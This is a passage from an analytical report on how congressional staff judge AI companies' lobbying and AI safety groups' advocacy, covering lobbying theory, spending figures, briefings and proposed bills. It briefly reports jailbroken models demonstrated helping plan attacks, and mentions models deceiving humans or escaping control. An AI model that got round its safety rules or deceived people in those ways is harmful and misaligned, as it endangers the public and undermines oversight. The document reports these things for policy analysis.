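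Companies can also offer jobs in the district. OpenAI and Anthropic employ few people outside a handful of cities, so in most districts the jobs argument depends on data centers, which are less popular than a factory would be. Fortune (2026) cites a March Pew survey in which about a third of Americans thought data centers were, on balance, bad for the environment, energy bills and life nearby.

### Why lobbyists visit people who already agree

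Political scientists have three main theories of what lobbyists do. In exchange theories, lobbyists trade campaign contributions for votes. In persuasion theories, they provide information that changes a legislator's mind. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue instead that lobbyists mostly help like-minded legislators get more done.

They find several problems with the theory that lobbyists exchange contributions for votes. One careful study of farm bills estimated that farm groups bought votes by raising their contributions by only $180 during the 1985 debate and $130 during the 1990 debate, which is implausibly cheap. Nobody can enforce such a deal if either side breaks it. Think tanks with no money to give also get meetings.

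Persuasion doesn't easily explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with allies and rather little with undecided members, the ones to concentrate on if the aim is to change votes. Members also get plenty of information elsewhere, from party leaders, colleagues and committee reports, and they don't need much of it to vote yes or no.

Hall and Deardorff start instead from the fact that influencing a bill takes work and offices are short of time. A lobbyist's help is like a matching grant, in which a donor adds money only if the recipient also spends some. A simplified version of the idea, with a match rate m, is:

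work done on the issue = (1 + m) × hours the office spends on it

Suppose an aide can spend five hours a week on AI, and a company's staff do two hours of useful research and drafting for each of the aide's. The office then gets 15 hours of work done each week. An office that doesn't care about the issue spends no hours on it, so the company's offer adds nothing. An office that opposes the company wouldn't want the help. This explains why lobbyists visit their allies, even if nobody changes their mind or sells a vote.

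Later research has mostly supported the theory. Serlin and You (2026), who study trade policy, write that the rival exchange theory is at odds with a large body of evidence on how lobbying works. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (2019) adds that policymakers sometimes induce the help they get. An office might, for example, put little work into a subject because it expects a lobbyist to do the rest. In *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues used interviews and a survey of congressional staff and found that offices ask stakeholders for their opinions as well as responding to those they receive.

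If the subsidy theory holds for AI, company lobbying mainly affects which proposals congressional offices work on. Companies would give a member who already opposes audits free research, draft amendments and a list of likely allies, while a member who favors audits would have to find that help elsewhere.

The theory may fit frontier AI less well than it fits farm subsidies. It applies to legislators who know what they want, and many offices have no settled view on whether a model could escape human control. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, under conditions they consider uncommon. Frontier AI may well meet those conditions, because the subject is new and technical and the lobbyist's employer holds most of the facts.

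### Who gets to meet senior staff

Contributions might still help donors get meetings even if they don't buy votes. It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether they do, because groups give to members of Congress they like, and members like to meet groups they agree with. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem by running an experiment on real congressional offices.

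In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action emailed 191 House offices to seek support for a bill to ban a chemical. All the offices belonged to representatives of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. The emails requested a half-hour meeting with about a dozen local members of the group, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The researchers sorted the offices into sets of three similar ones and randomly picked one from each set to receive an email describing the visitors as "active political donors". The other two received the same email with "concerned constituents" instead. The emails did not suggest that anyone had donated to the representative being contacted.

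| Most senior person the office offered | Described as donors (64 offices) | Described as constituents (127 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| The member or the chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official, down to legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors were no more likely than constituents to get a meeting, but they were much more likely to get one with someone important. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The effect is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain because the percentages in the top row represent only eight of 64 offices for donors and three of 127 for constituents.

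The experiment can't explain why donors did better. Offices may have hoped for money, but they may also have assumed that donors knew more or cared more. The experiment also provides almost no evidence on whether the meetings mattered, since only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, and the share was the same in both groups.

The study did not involve AI companies, but I see no reason to think their executives would get less access than a dozen local activists. The result suggests that on an AI bill, a company with known donors can start with the chief of staff, while a group without them explains its case to a legislative assistant and hopes the assistant's memo reaches senior staff.

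### Mistaking businesses for voters

Access matters more because senior staff don't have a good independent sense of what voters want. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) reported this in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*. In August 2016 they surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors, and 101 people from 91 offices replied, a response rate of 9.6%. Respondents guessed what percentage of people in their member's district or state agreed with each of five policies, and the researchers compared the guesses with estimates from large public surveys.

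Aides guessed poorly on all five policies. 91% of respondents underestimated their constituents' support for background checks for gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Aides with more years in Congress were not more accurate, and in general neither were those who worked for a member in a close race. Aides tended to think that voters shared their own opinions.

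Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups, relative to unions and other mass-membership groups, were less accurate. Aides to members who got more of their campaign money from the industries concerned were also less accurate. These are correlations. The researchers also counted business groups together with conservative ones such as the National Rifle Association, so the survey can't separate the effect of hearing from companies from the effect of hearing from conservative groups.

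The survey also contained two small experiments. One used a technique for getting honest answers to awkward questions. Half the respondents saw four statements about people who had given them a new perspective on a policy, such as a business representative or another party's staffer, and reported only how many were true. The other half saw the same four plus "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member". The difference between the averages estimates how many agreed with the extra statement:

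3.30 − 2.84 ≈ 0.45, or about 45% of senior staff

The 45% is a very rough estimate, since the standard 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to nearly 100%. The statement also describes learning something new from a donor's lobbyist, which is different from changing a recommendation because of the donation.

In the other experiment, respondents imagined receiving letters about a bill. Of those told that the writers worked for a large local company, 62% thought the letters were at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens group. The gap is large, although each group of respondents had between 17 and 36 people and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance.

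The result is also strange, because employees writing about a bill that affects their employer are hardly representative of the district. A telecommunications lobbyist whom Hertel-Fernandez interviewed for a separate book said that, with such letters, a lobbyist can tell a member that the company has 3,500 workers in the district who care about the issue.

None of the five policies concerned AI, so the exact percentages don't apply to it, but staff probably still treat a local employer as speaking for the district. Forty letters against an audit bill from workers at a data center show only what one company's workforce was willing to sign.

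### How much AI companies spend

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. The figures below are in millions of dollars and cover lobbying on every subject, including taxes, privacy and trade.

| Company | One quarter of 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 (third quarter) | 7.1 | Nearly 6 |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | 3.6 (third quarter) | 4.1 | 5.3 |
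| Microsoft | 2.0 (third quarter) | 2.6 | About 3 |
| Anthropic | 0.91 (second quarter) | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 0.77 (second quarter) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia | Not included | 1.3 | 1.25 |

The 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and, for the two AI developers, from Axios (2025). The OpenAI figure combines its for-profit and nonprofit arms. The spring 2026 and winter figures come from Issue One, and Tech Oversight, another advocacy group, reprinted the winter ones. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent a further $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology firm.

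Anthropic's spending more than doubled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, but Meta still spent about three times as much. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, spent $790,000 in the second quarter of 2025, close to what the AI developers spent.

Spending on AI alone is harder to establish because lobbyists list the subjects they worked on without dividing the money among them. Any figure therefore depends on how the analyst counts clients who lobbied on both AI and other subjects. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. That is about 2% of the $5.33 billion that all organizations spent on federal lobbying that year, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*.

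Totals from different watchdogs can disagree too. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 23% from the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies add up to $4.4 million. Double counting could explain the difference. LegiList points out that a company's own total is meant to include what it pays outside lobbying firms, so adding those firms' reports to it counts the same money twice.

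The number of lobbyists working for AI companies may matter more to staff than how much the companies spend on lobbying. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, about three for every five members of Congress. Many of them work on other subjects, but the companies have enough people to send someone to any office that asks.

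### When the lobbyist is a former colleague

Some of the lobbyists who meet with congressional aides used to be aides themselves. Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going—Congress* (2026) quotes Greta Joynes, a former Republican congressional aide who now runs the technology practice at the lobbying firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck. According to Bloomberg Government, a retired Virginia congressman leads another firm that has become prominent in AI lobbying, and a former Google lawyer who dealt with Congress for the company runs a third.

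Former aides know how to write a one-page summary that a legislative director will read and which committee lawyer to call, but they don't necessarily know much about AI. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology lobbying group Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that anyone who had lobbied on tech policy had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist.

The prospect of becoming a lobbyist also gives current aides a reason to stay on good terms with companies. Connections to members are very valuable to aspiring lobbyists, as Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues note, and lobbying jobs pay more than congressional ones. But aides are employable because of their reputation for competence and loyalty to the member, and an aide who gave a company bad advice for free would damage that reputation. No study seems to have tested whether aides who later lobbied for AI companies treated them differently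 beforehand.

### The classified briefings of April 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee separate classified briefings on new models with strong hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The staff had to learn about the danger from the companies that had created it. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from public release because the model could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers.

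A committee aide described the briefings as "proactive engagement" and said they covered risks to critical infrastructure. They also touched on a memo in which the White House accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had held several such briefings for House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff.

Staff needed this information, and at that point almost no one but the companies could have supplied it. But each company stood to gain from how it presented the information. A frightening model also impresses potential customers, such as banks and governments that want to find flaws in their own systems first. Holding the model back makes the developer look responsible, and a warning about Chinese copying supports policies that would protect the company's business. The companies' accounts could be accurate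 and still omit inconvenient facts.

Secrecy made the companies' accounts harder to check, because an aide can't discuss a classified claim with a professor who lacks a clearance. But the committee heard the companies separately, so staff could ask both the same questions and compare the answers. Both companies were also arranging to give federal agencies access to the models, which would eventually let government testers confirm or correct what staff had heard.

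At a different briefing around the same time, members watched demonstrations of how jailbroken models, which users have manipulated to get around their safety rules, could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" and said that guardrails were needed. Demonstrations are valuable because they are harder to exaggerate than slides, although whoever runs them still chooses what to show.

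### Reading a divided industry

AI companies disagree about regulation, and the disagreements are useful to staff. Each position below was current in late 2026 or is the company's most recent clear one.

| Company | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants mandatory risk assessments and outside testing; lobbies on export controls and safety standards | Sells access to frontier models |
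| OpenAI | Its chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a call in September to slow AI development; the company has opposed state AI rules | Sells access to frontier models |
| Google | Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the same call | Sells frontier models, but earns most of its money from advertising |
| Meta | Has opposed state AI rules | Sells advertising, and uses AI throughout its products |
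| Nvidia | Has argued against strict limits on chip exports | Sells chips to most AI developers |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Has opposed state AI rules | Owns stakes in AI start-ups |

Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists the subjects Anthropic lobbied on, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* describes the opposition to state rules. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Altman and Hassabis supported a call to slow down. Backing such a call commits a company to very little, since it contains no specific provisions to object to. An aide would learn more by asking OpenAI and Google which sections of the FRONTIER Act they support.

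Most of the biggest spenders on AI policy are not asking for strict rules, and an aide who simply counts visits will count more from them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated this when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic lobbies for safety standards and has given $40 million to a political group that favors AI regulation.

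Most positions in the table match the company's business interests, so on their own they are weak evidence of whether a policy is wise. Nvidia would lose sales under tighter export controls, whereas Anthropic would lose none and its Chinese competitors would struggle to get chips. Either company may be right, but an aide could have predicted both positions from the companies' business interests alone.

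A company's statement deserves more weight when it goes against the company's interest. If Nvidia conceded that smugglers were getting its chips into China, or Anthropic conceded that a proposed safety test didn't work, that would be worth writing down. A claim also deserves more weight when opponents agree on it. If Meta and Anthropic disagree about whether to require a particular audit but both say it would take about six weeks, that estimate is probably right.

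A company can praise a bill in public while its trade association, which speaks for many companies, works to weaken it. When an association opposes a bill, an aide can ask which members asked it to.

### The charge that companies want rules to shut out rivals

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. David Sacks, a venture investor who advises President Trump, dismissed it as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. The phrase originally described an agency that serves the industry it is supposed to regulate. In AI debates it usually means that large companies are asking for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

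Others had made the charge before. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, a New York Post story (Earle, 2026), reported that some lawmakers suspected a disguised power grab, and quoted James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argued that big business doesn't need to capture AI regulations because it created them.

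It can make economic sense for a large company to support a law that raises its own costs. Suppose that complying with the law costs every company $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. The large company might willingly pay that much to put the small one at a disadvantage.

Whether Amodei's plan would work this way depends on its provisions and whom they cover. The plan targets frontier labs, and Amodei opposes a general pause.

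| Provision | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|
| Mandatory risk assessments | A largely fixed cost, so it weighs most on the smallest company covered |
| Outside testing | The same, plus delay if there are too few qualified testers |
| Evaluators inside the labs | Intrusive for everyone, and most of all for a company with valuable secrets |
| Government power to block risky training | Could stop the leader, or a newcomer trying to catch up |
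| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Delays the leader first, but a follower would face the same wait on reaching that level |

The plan would hurt Anthropic, which has some of the strongest models and would be among the first to have to wait. A company interested only in hurting competitors could have asked for a rule that was easier on itself, such as an expensive license it already qualified for. But if every lab has to wait at each step, their ranking may not change much, which would benefit whichever lab is ahead.

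Rules of this kind would do little harm to start-ups that build products on other companies' models. They are most likely to hurt labs just large enough to be covered, so the thresholds matter more than the companies' motives. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for the largest companies, which answers most of the critics' objection. But the critics have a point about its lowest tier, which has no minimum size.

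An aide can use an amendment to test the charge that large companies support safety rules because the rules would burden small labs. The sponsor could raise the threshold at which the rules apply, scale fees to revenue or have the government pay for the tests. These changes would remove much of the advantage to large companies and keep most of the protection. A company that sincerely wants safety rules should accept them, so opposition would be some evidence that it has other motives.

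The charge is also weaker than its proponents tend to assume. A company can benefit from a rule that is good for the public, as makers of safe cars do from crash standards. Companies can also profit from having no rules. Issue One notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the venture investor Marc Andreessen have all received seats on the White House's AI advisory council. Disqualifying Amodei's advice because of his commercial interest would mean disqualifying theirs too.

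### Checks open to an aide

The easiest way for staff to check a company's claim is to call a competitor. If Anthropic says that a security requirement is feasible, Google's engineers will know whether it is and may be willing to explain why if it isn't. It helps to ask about a specific number or deadline, because a competitor asked whether a bill is good will just give its own position. A customer can be an even better source, since a hospital that buys AI services wants them to be safe and cheap and has no stake in which developer wins.

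An aide can also compare a company's public statements with its lobbying. Anyone can search lobbying disclosures by client and issue for free on LegiList and the government's own databases. The filings often identify the bills a company lobbied on, but companies don't have to reveal which side they took. An aide who finds the FRONTIER Act in a company's filing can ask the company's lobbyist for the text of any changes it requested. If an executive testified in favor of outside audits but the requested changes would make them optional, the member can ask about the discrepancy at the next hearing.

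Staff can't always use a hearing to test what companies say. According to Issue One, the White House intervened to spare Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Alphabet's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing planned for July 2026. Staff can also check annual reports, in which publicly traded companies must warn investors about serious risks. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, so a risk that appears in the annual report but not in the lobbyist's handout is worth raising.

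A lobbyist's other clients matter too. Of the 324 lobbyists Issue One counted, 31 worked for outside firms that represented two or more of the six companies. A lobbyist who represents both a chip seller and an AI developer may avoid subjects on which the two disagree.

The same caution applies to research that looks independent. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard working paper, draws on interviews with technology executives, members of Congress and staff, and proposes a market of private auditors for AI. Its first author is a former IBM executive who invests in start-ups, which the paper discloses in its opening pages. The proposal may well be a good one, but an aide who cites it as a neutral academic view should expect someone on the other side to know about those industry ties.

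The best check on a company's claim about what its model can do is someone in government who has tested the model. The Commerce Department's AI testing center can sometimes confirm a company's account, and committee staff with clearances can ask the intelligence agencies about classified claims. An aide in a personal office may have neither option before a vote. It then helps to ask the company to put its claim in writing, with the test it ran and the result, because lobbyists tend to be more careful in writing than in meetings.

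## How staff weigh what AI safety groups say

Aides can usually get the case against a company's claims from an AI safety group. These groups don't sell AI, but they depend on donors who worry about it, and a group that decided the danger was exaggerated would struggle to raise money. They also have a harder job than company lobbyists, who can point to a data center and its jobs, because they are asking aides to spend time on a disaster that has never happened.

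Nearly everything known about meetings between congressional staff and AI safety groups comes from the groups themselves. Wagstaff (2025) drew on experience as an aide in *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*, a talk to a summer school at Brown University. Few other aides have discussed such work in public, and none seems to have published a detailed account of meetings with safety groups.

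There are three main records from the visitors' side. Akash and hath describe Akash Wasil's meetings in 2023. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, described that group's work in May 2025. ControlAI, a nonprofit that began its campaign in Britain, reports on its more recent work in the United States.

| | Wasil | Center for AI Policy | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | May and June 2023 | June 2023 to May 2025 | Since mid-2025 |
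| Meetings reported | 50 to 70 | 406 | More than 100 |
| Main request | Feedback on a licensing plan | Mandatory audits of frontier models | A global ban on superintelligence |
| What the authors wanted from readers | Donations to the Center for AI Policy, which a friend ran | Donations to keep the center open | A budget of $50 million a year or more |

All three had a reason to make the meetings sound productive. Wasil disclosed the friendship, and Green-Lowe was frank about needing money within 30 days.

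### Wasil's meetings in 2023

Wasil had little policy experience when he sent a mass email to aides who covered technology. He doubted that any other subject would have produced so many replies. ChatGPT was about six months old, and aides wanted someone to explain it to them.

Most staff had no fixed view, though he had expected them to laugh at the idea of extinction. They asked what a large language model was and how many companies built frontier AI. Some brought up deepfakes, and others asked how Congress could regulate AI without slowing innovation or losing to China.

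About four aides cared a great deal about extinction risk and were in a position to help advance a bill. Three worked for Democrats and one for a Republican. Meetings with them made up 6% to 8% of the total, and Wasil thought most of the trip's value probably came from finding them. Some aides sent him their offices' drafts or introduced him to colleagues, and he met two members of Congress this way.

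Wasil warned that the rest was hard to judge, because aides are supposed to be kind and won't tell a visitor that he wasted their time. A commenter who had tried similar work in 2018 wrote that offices hire many aides for their skill at pretending to listen. The commenter also argued that the members with the least power are the easiest to meet, and asked why Wasil had never mentioned committees in his account. Wasil agreed that committees were extremely important.

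The commenter is anonymous and offered no data, but the point about access is plausible. A mass email gets replies from aides who have time to answer it, and they may not be the ones who can advance a bill. Politeness doesn't explain why a few aides sent Wasil unfinished drafts, though, because they could have been polite without sharing them.

In reflections added later to Akash and hath's account, Wasil gives visitors different advice. By then, aides had heard that AI mattered for national security, so repeating it was less useful. Wasil recommended explaining exactly how things could go wrong, especially through misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. He also recommended bringing legislative language or a memo with a specific request.

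Wasil thought that visitors had to address Washington's usual response to a dangerous new technology, which is to make sure that the United States develops it first. An aide who works on defense will naturally apply this to AI. It makes sense if the main danger is a hostile country with better AI, but being first doesn't protect against a system that its own developers can't control. A group that doesn't address this response may leave the aide more worried than before and in favor of developing AI faster.

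He added that American officials judge any agreement by what it does for American interests, and that foreign organizations often forget this when they talk about what is best for humanity.

### The Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers without political experience launched the Center for AI Policy in June 2023. It later hired people who had worked in Congress for years, including a former legislative director to a Republican congressman. By 2025 it had ten employees, two of whom lobbied all 535 offices and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

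Green-Lowe wrote that the center met about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in both chambers. But its 406 meetings over roughly eight quarters average about 51 a quarter, or fewer than one for every ten members of Congress. The pace probably rose as the center hired more people, but most offices still can't have met with it that often. Green-Lowe may have been referring to a short list of important aides.

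The center's representatives had met more than 50 aides before they finished drafting a bill, according to the introduction to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, an interview with Green-Lowe and a colleague, Jakub Kraus. They then wrote the sort of text that aides had asked Wasil for. The center published its model legislation, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024. It has four main parts:

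- Developers of the most advanced models would have to undergo private audits. A small government office would check the audits and could block a model's release if it found one inadequate.
- Companies that jointly caused a catastrophe would share liability, so a developer couldn't pass the blame to a small business partner with no money. The government could sue on the public's behalf. Private groups could sue after at least $1 billion in tangible damage.
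- The largest data centers would have to meet security standards and know who their customers were. Wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter.
- The government could act at once if an AI system was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

The center revised the bill in April 2025 to make it more attractive to Republicans, giving private auditors a larger role and government agencies a smaller one. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 also combines private auditors with emergency powers. Nothing in the public record shows that its sponsors took either idea from the center.

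The best result Green-Lowe reported is that three offices accepted the center's edits to their own bills. Some of the changes strengthened a proposed safety office or protected its officials' financial independence. None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe described the members as relatively senior but didn't name them, because naming them would break Washington's norms, so outsiders can't check the claim.

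Three offices quoted the center's endorsement in press releases for their bills. Several also invited it to propose AI safety measures for defense and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen. Green-Lowe conceded that even an unwelcome group can get a meeting or two with a legislative correspondent, because humoring a visitor is easier than refusing one. He considered repeated meetings with legislative directors and committee lawyers better evidence of interest, which seems right because senior staff have less time for courtesy meetings.

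In the appeal, Green-Lowe also writes that many aides and a few members worked hard to get a sober assessment of catastrophic risk into Congress's two main AI reports. The final texts didn't reflect their views, and the word "existential" appeared only in footnotes that dismissed the danger as unsupported by rigorous evidence.

By May 2025 the center had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. Its income had fallen by more than half. Green-Lowe listed eight funders that had turned it down, including Open Philanthropy. Some said politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, and others had heard from third parties that the center was a poor investment. None offered a specific criticism. The center appears to have closed later that year.

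The funders' refusals count somewhat against Green-Lowe's account, because those funders shared his concerns and knew the field. But they may also have wanted to avoid press coverage like that received by donors to congressional AI fellowships. After the center closed, aides who had relied on it for two years had to find someone else to call.

### ControlAI in Congress

*Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour) reports that ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices, about one in six, in five months with about one employee on the work. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Reaching 18 members in person is unusual for a new group.

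ControlAI tells offices that superintelligence could cause human extinction and asks for a worldwide ban on building it. It declines to support measures that don't address extinction, such as a moratorium on data centers.

ControlAI doesn't seem to have published an account of what it learned in Congress like the two it has published on Britain. Miotti and colleagues write only that they are "cautiously optimistic" about meeting members face to face, and that they might spend much of the time with staff instead. They list public statements by American politicians, congressional hearings and steps toward a treaty as results they expect, not results they have achieved. They count 120 legislators who have publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, of whom 110 are in the United Kingdom and about ten are in all the other countries where it works combined.

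ControlAI also says it has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. Miotti (2026) earlier reported 160,000 messages from 30,000 people in the United States and Britain, or about five each. At that rate, the larger total probably came from about 40,000 voters, an unknown share of whom are British.

The proposal in Congress closest to what ControlAI wants came from the left. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. This was the first such call by a prominent American politician, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, released the details three weeks later. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also pause advanced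 AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it.

There is no public evidence that ControlAI's briefings led to the bill. An aide reading the bill would also find a drafting problem, because the ban might cover far more than its name suggests. It applies to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and Casar's examples include the capacity to deceive humans, which chatbots already on sale have.

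### Groups with narrower requests

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has focused on more moderate proposals, such as money for NIST to develop voluntary standards and public computing power for academic researchers. Green-Lowe, whose group endorsed similar bills, thought such bills would probably pass once Congress turned to AI, so extra lobbying would add little. CAIS AF, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, lists four priorities: American leadership in chip manufacturing, security for computing power, preventing malicious use, and American leadership in international cooperation. An aide to a senator on the Armed Services Committee could present any of these priorities to the senator without mentioning loss of control over AI.

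Proposals like these find sponsors in both parties more easily. On the day Sanders announced the ban, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the bill would have NIST publish voluntary guidelines to help organizations deploy AI agents safely.

The AI Kill Switch Act shows that groups with very different aims can support the same bill. When the bill came out, Rep. Lieu's office quoted ARI's president, Brad Carson, and ControlAI's US director, Connor Leahy. Carson compared the bill to keeping a foot ready at the brake. Leahy called it "a great step in the right direction" and said more work was needed on extinction risk. The AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI also supported the bill.

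The Sanders-Casar ban divided the groups. Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". It is much harder for an aide to recommend a bill to a member when a safety group considers it excessive than when several safety groups support it.

### What gets a group invited back

One of the most common questions staff asked the Center for AI Policy was what some other group thought of its policy. Green-Lowe explained that most offices want to support only bills with a good chance of passing, which depends on who supports and opposes them. A group that has already talked to the open-source developers and the trade associations can answer immediately, and the aide can put the answer in the memo.

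Endorsements matter for the same reason, and small bills can lack them. The center was the only organization listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a 2024 bill that would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for laboratories selling synthetic DNA. The bill aimed to stop terrorists from ordering a weapon that AI had helped them design. Green-Lowe was dismayed that no one else had endorsed it, because a congressional office could take the lack of endorsements to mean that experts didn't consider the risk important.

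Short documents help. Wasil and colleagues wrote a paper of more than 20 pages for a federal agency, and Wasil later wished it were much shorter. Halfway through the trip he began carrying a one-page summary, and he would also have liked to bring a short draft bill. A bill also shows an aide what the group is willing to leave out.

A visitor also needs a request that the office can carry out, because "Take AI risk seriously" gives an aide nothing to recommend. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) and its sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describe ControlAI's work in the British parliaments. Halfway through one explanation, a legislator interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez has since tried to mention possible next steps earlier in the meeting. In Congress,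 what a member can do depends on their committees.

Basic explanations can be more useful than arguments. An American advocate whom García Martínez quotes met at least five offices in December 2024, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, that were surprised to learn existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. The advocate also met a representative who didn't know that people can't simply read how a large language model reaches its answers. Someone without that background won't follow a visitor who starts with deceptive AI.

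Congressional offices have a reason to care about an issue when their constituents do. Aides pressed the Center for AI Policy on which part of the public it represented, so it began recruiting students. In February 2025 it brought teams from 14 universities to a House office building to demonstrate dangerous uses of AI. According to a statement from the center, aides tried tools that designed new viruses, faked audio and misrepresented drone deployments. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat trained as a physicist, toured the exhibits for half an hour.

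Green-Lowe thought that students from one university could seem idealistic and perhaps naive, while a coalition of 20 groups was harder to dismiss. The network later grew to 25 colleges, and the center hoped to recruit teachers, social workers and firefighters. Recruiting these workers might have worked better, because the senior aides Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed trusted letters from employees more than letters from a citizens' group. Offices might give a firefighter worried about AI-assisted attacks some of the weight they give employers, although nobody has tested this.

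Volunteers also visit offices on their own. Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* contains a four-page handout for the office and a one-page card for the volunteers. The handout includes polls, examples of AI misbehavior, warnings from scientists and company executives, and a policy plan based on existing national security powers. On the card, Torres reminds volunteers that they are building a relationship and prepares them to hear that the danger "sounds like science fiction".

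The card also describes ControlAI's 140 British briefings as "congressional". An aide who looked them up would find members of the House of Lords. The mistake is minor, but an aide who can't judge the science may well judge a group by whether its easily checked facts are right.

### Whether to talk about extinction

AI safety groups disagree about how to open meetings with congressional staff. Some would say at once that AI could kill everyone. Others would start with a danger the aide already recognizes, such as hacking or biological weapons, and bring up loss of control later or as one item on a list of risks.

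Miotti and colleagues argue for telling politicians at once that superintelligence threatens human survival. They think that governments will otherwise settle for half-measures, because a ban on superintelligence would mean giving up economic and military advantages. They also think most politicians have never heard about the risk, rather than having dismissed it, because experts soften what they say. At one hearing, a senator asked Sam Altman whether a written warning about superhuman machine intelligence had been about jobs. Altman talked about employment and didn't correct him.

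ControlAI's best evidence is from Britain. Its campaign statement opens with the point that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs consider the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Staff and members of Parliament who saw a draft predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, about one in three of the legislators García Martínez briefed had signed, and Miotti later put the rate at about one in two. More than 110 have now signed. The prediction was clearly wrong, and aides in Washington who make the same one could be wrong too.

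García Martínez attributes much of this to relying on other people's authority. Instead of having to prove that AI might cause extinction, an advocate can hand the legislator the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, whose signatories include the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading companies. One legislator was surprised to see Bill Gates among them. When others objected that the executives were promoting their own products, García Martínez would answer that independent scientists had also signed and that some employees had quit over the risk.

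There are several reasons to expect less in Congress. Of the 140 introductory briefings, 126 were with the legislators themselves and the rest were with staff alone, whereas in Washington an aide usually decides whether the member hears about the subject at all. About a third of the legislators sat in the House of Lords, whose members never face an election. The statement was also easy to sign. Signers repeat what experts have said and ask the government to keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems, without mentioning a ban.

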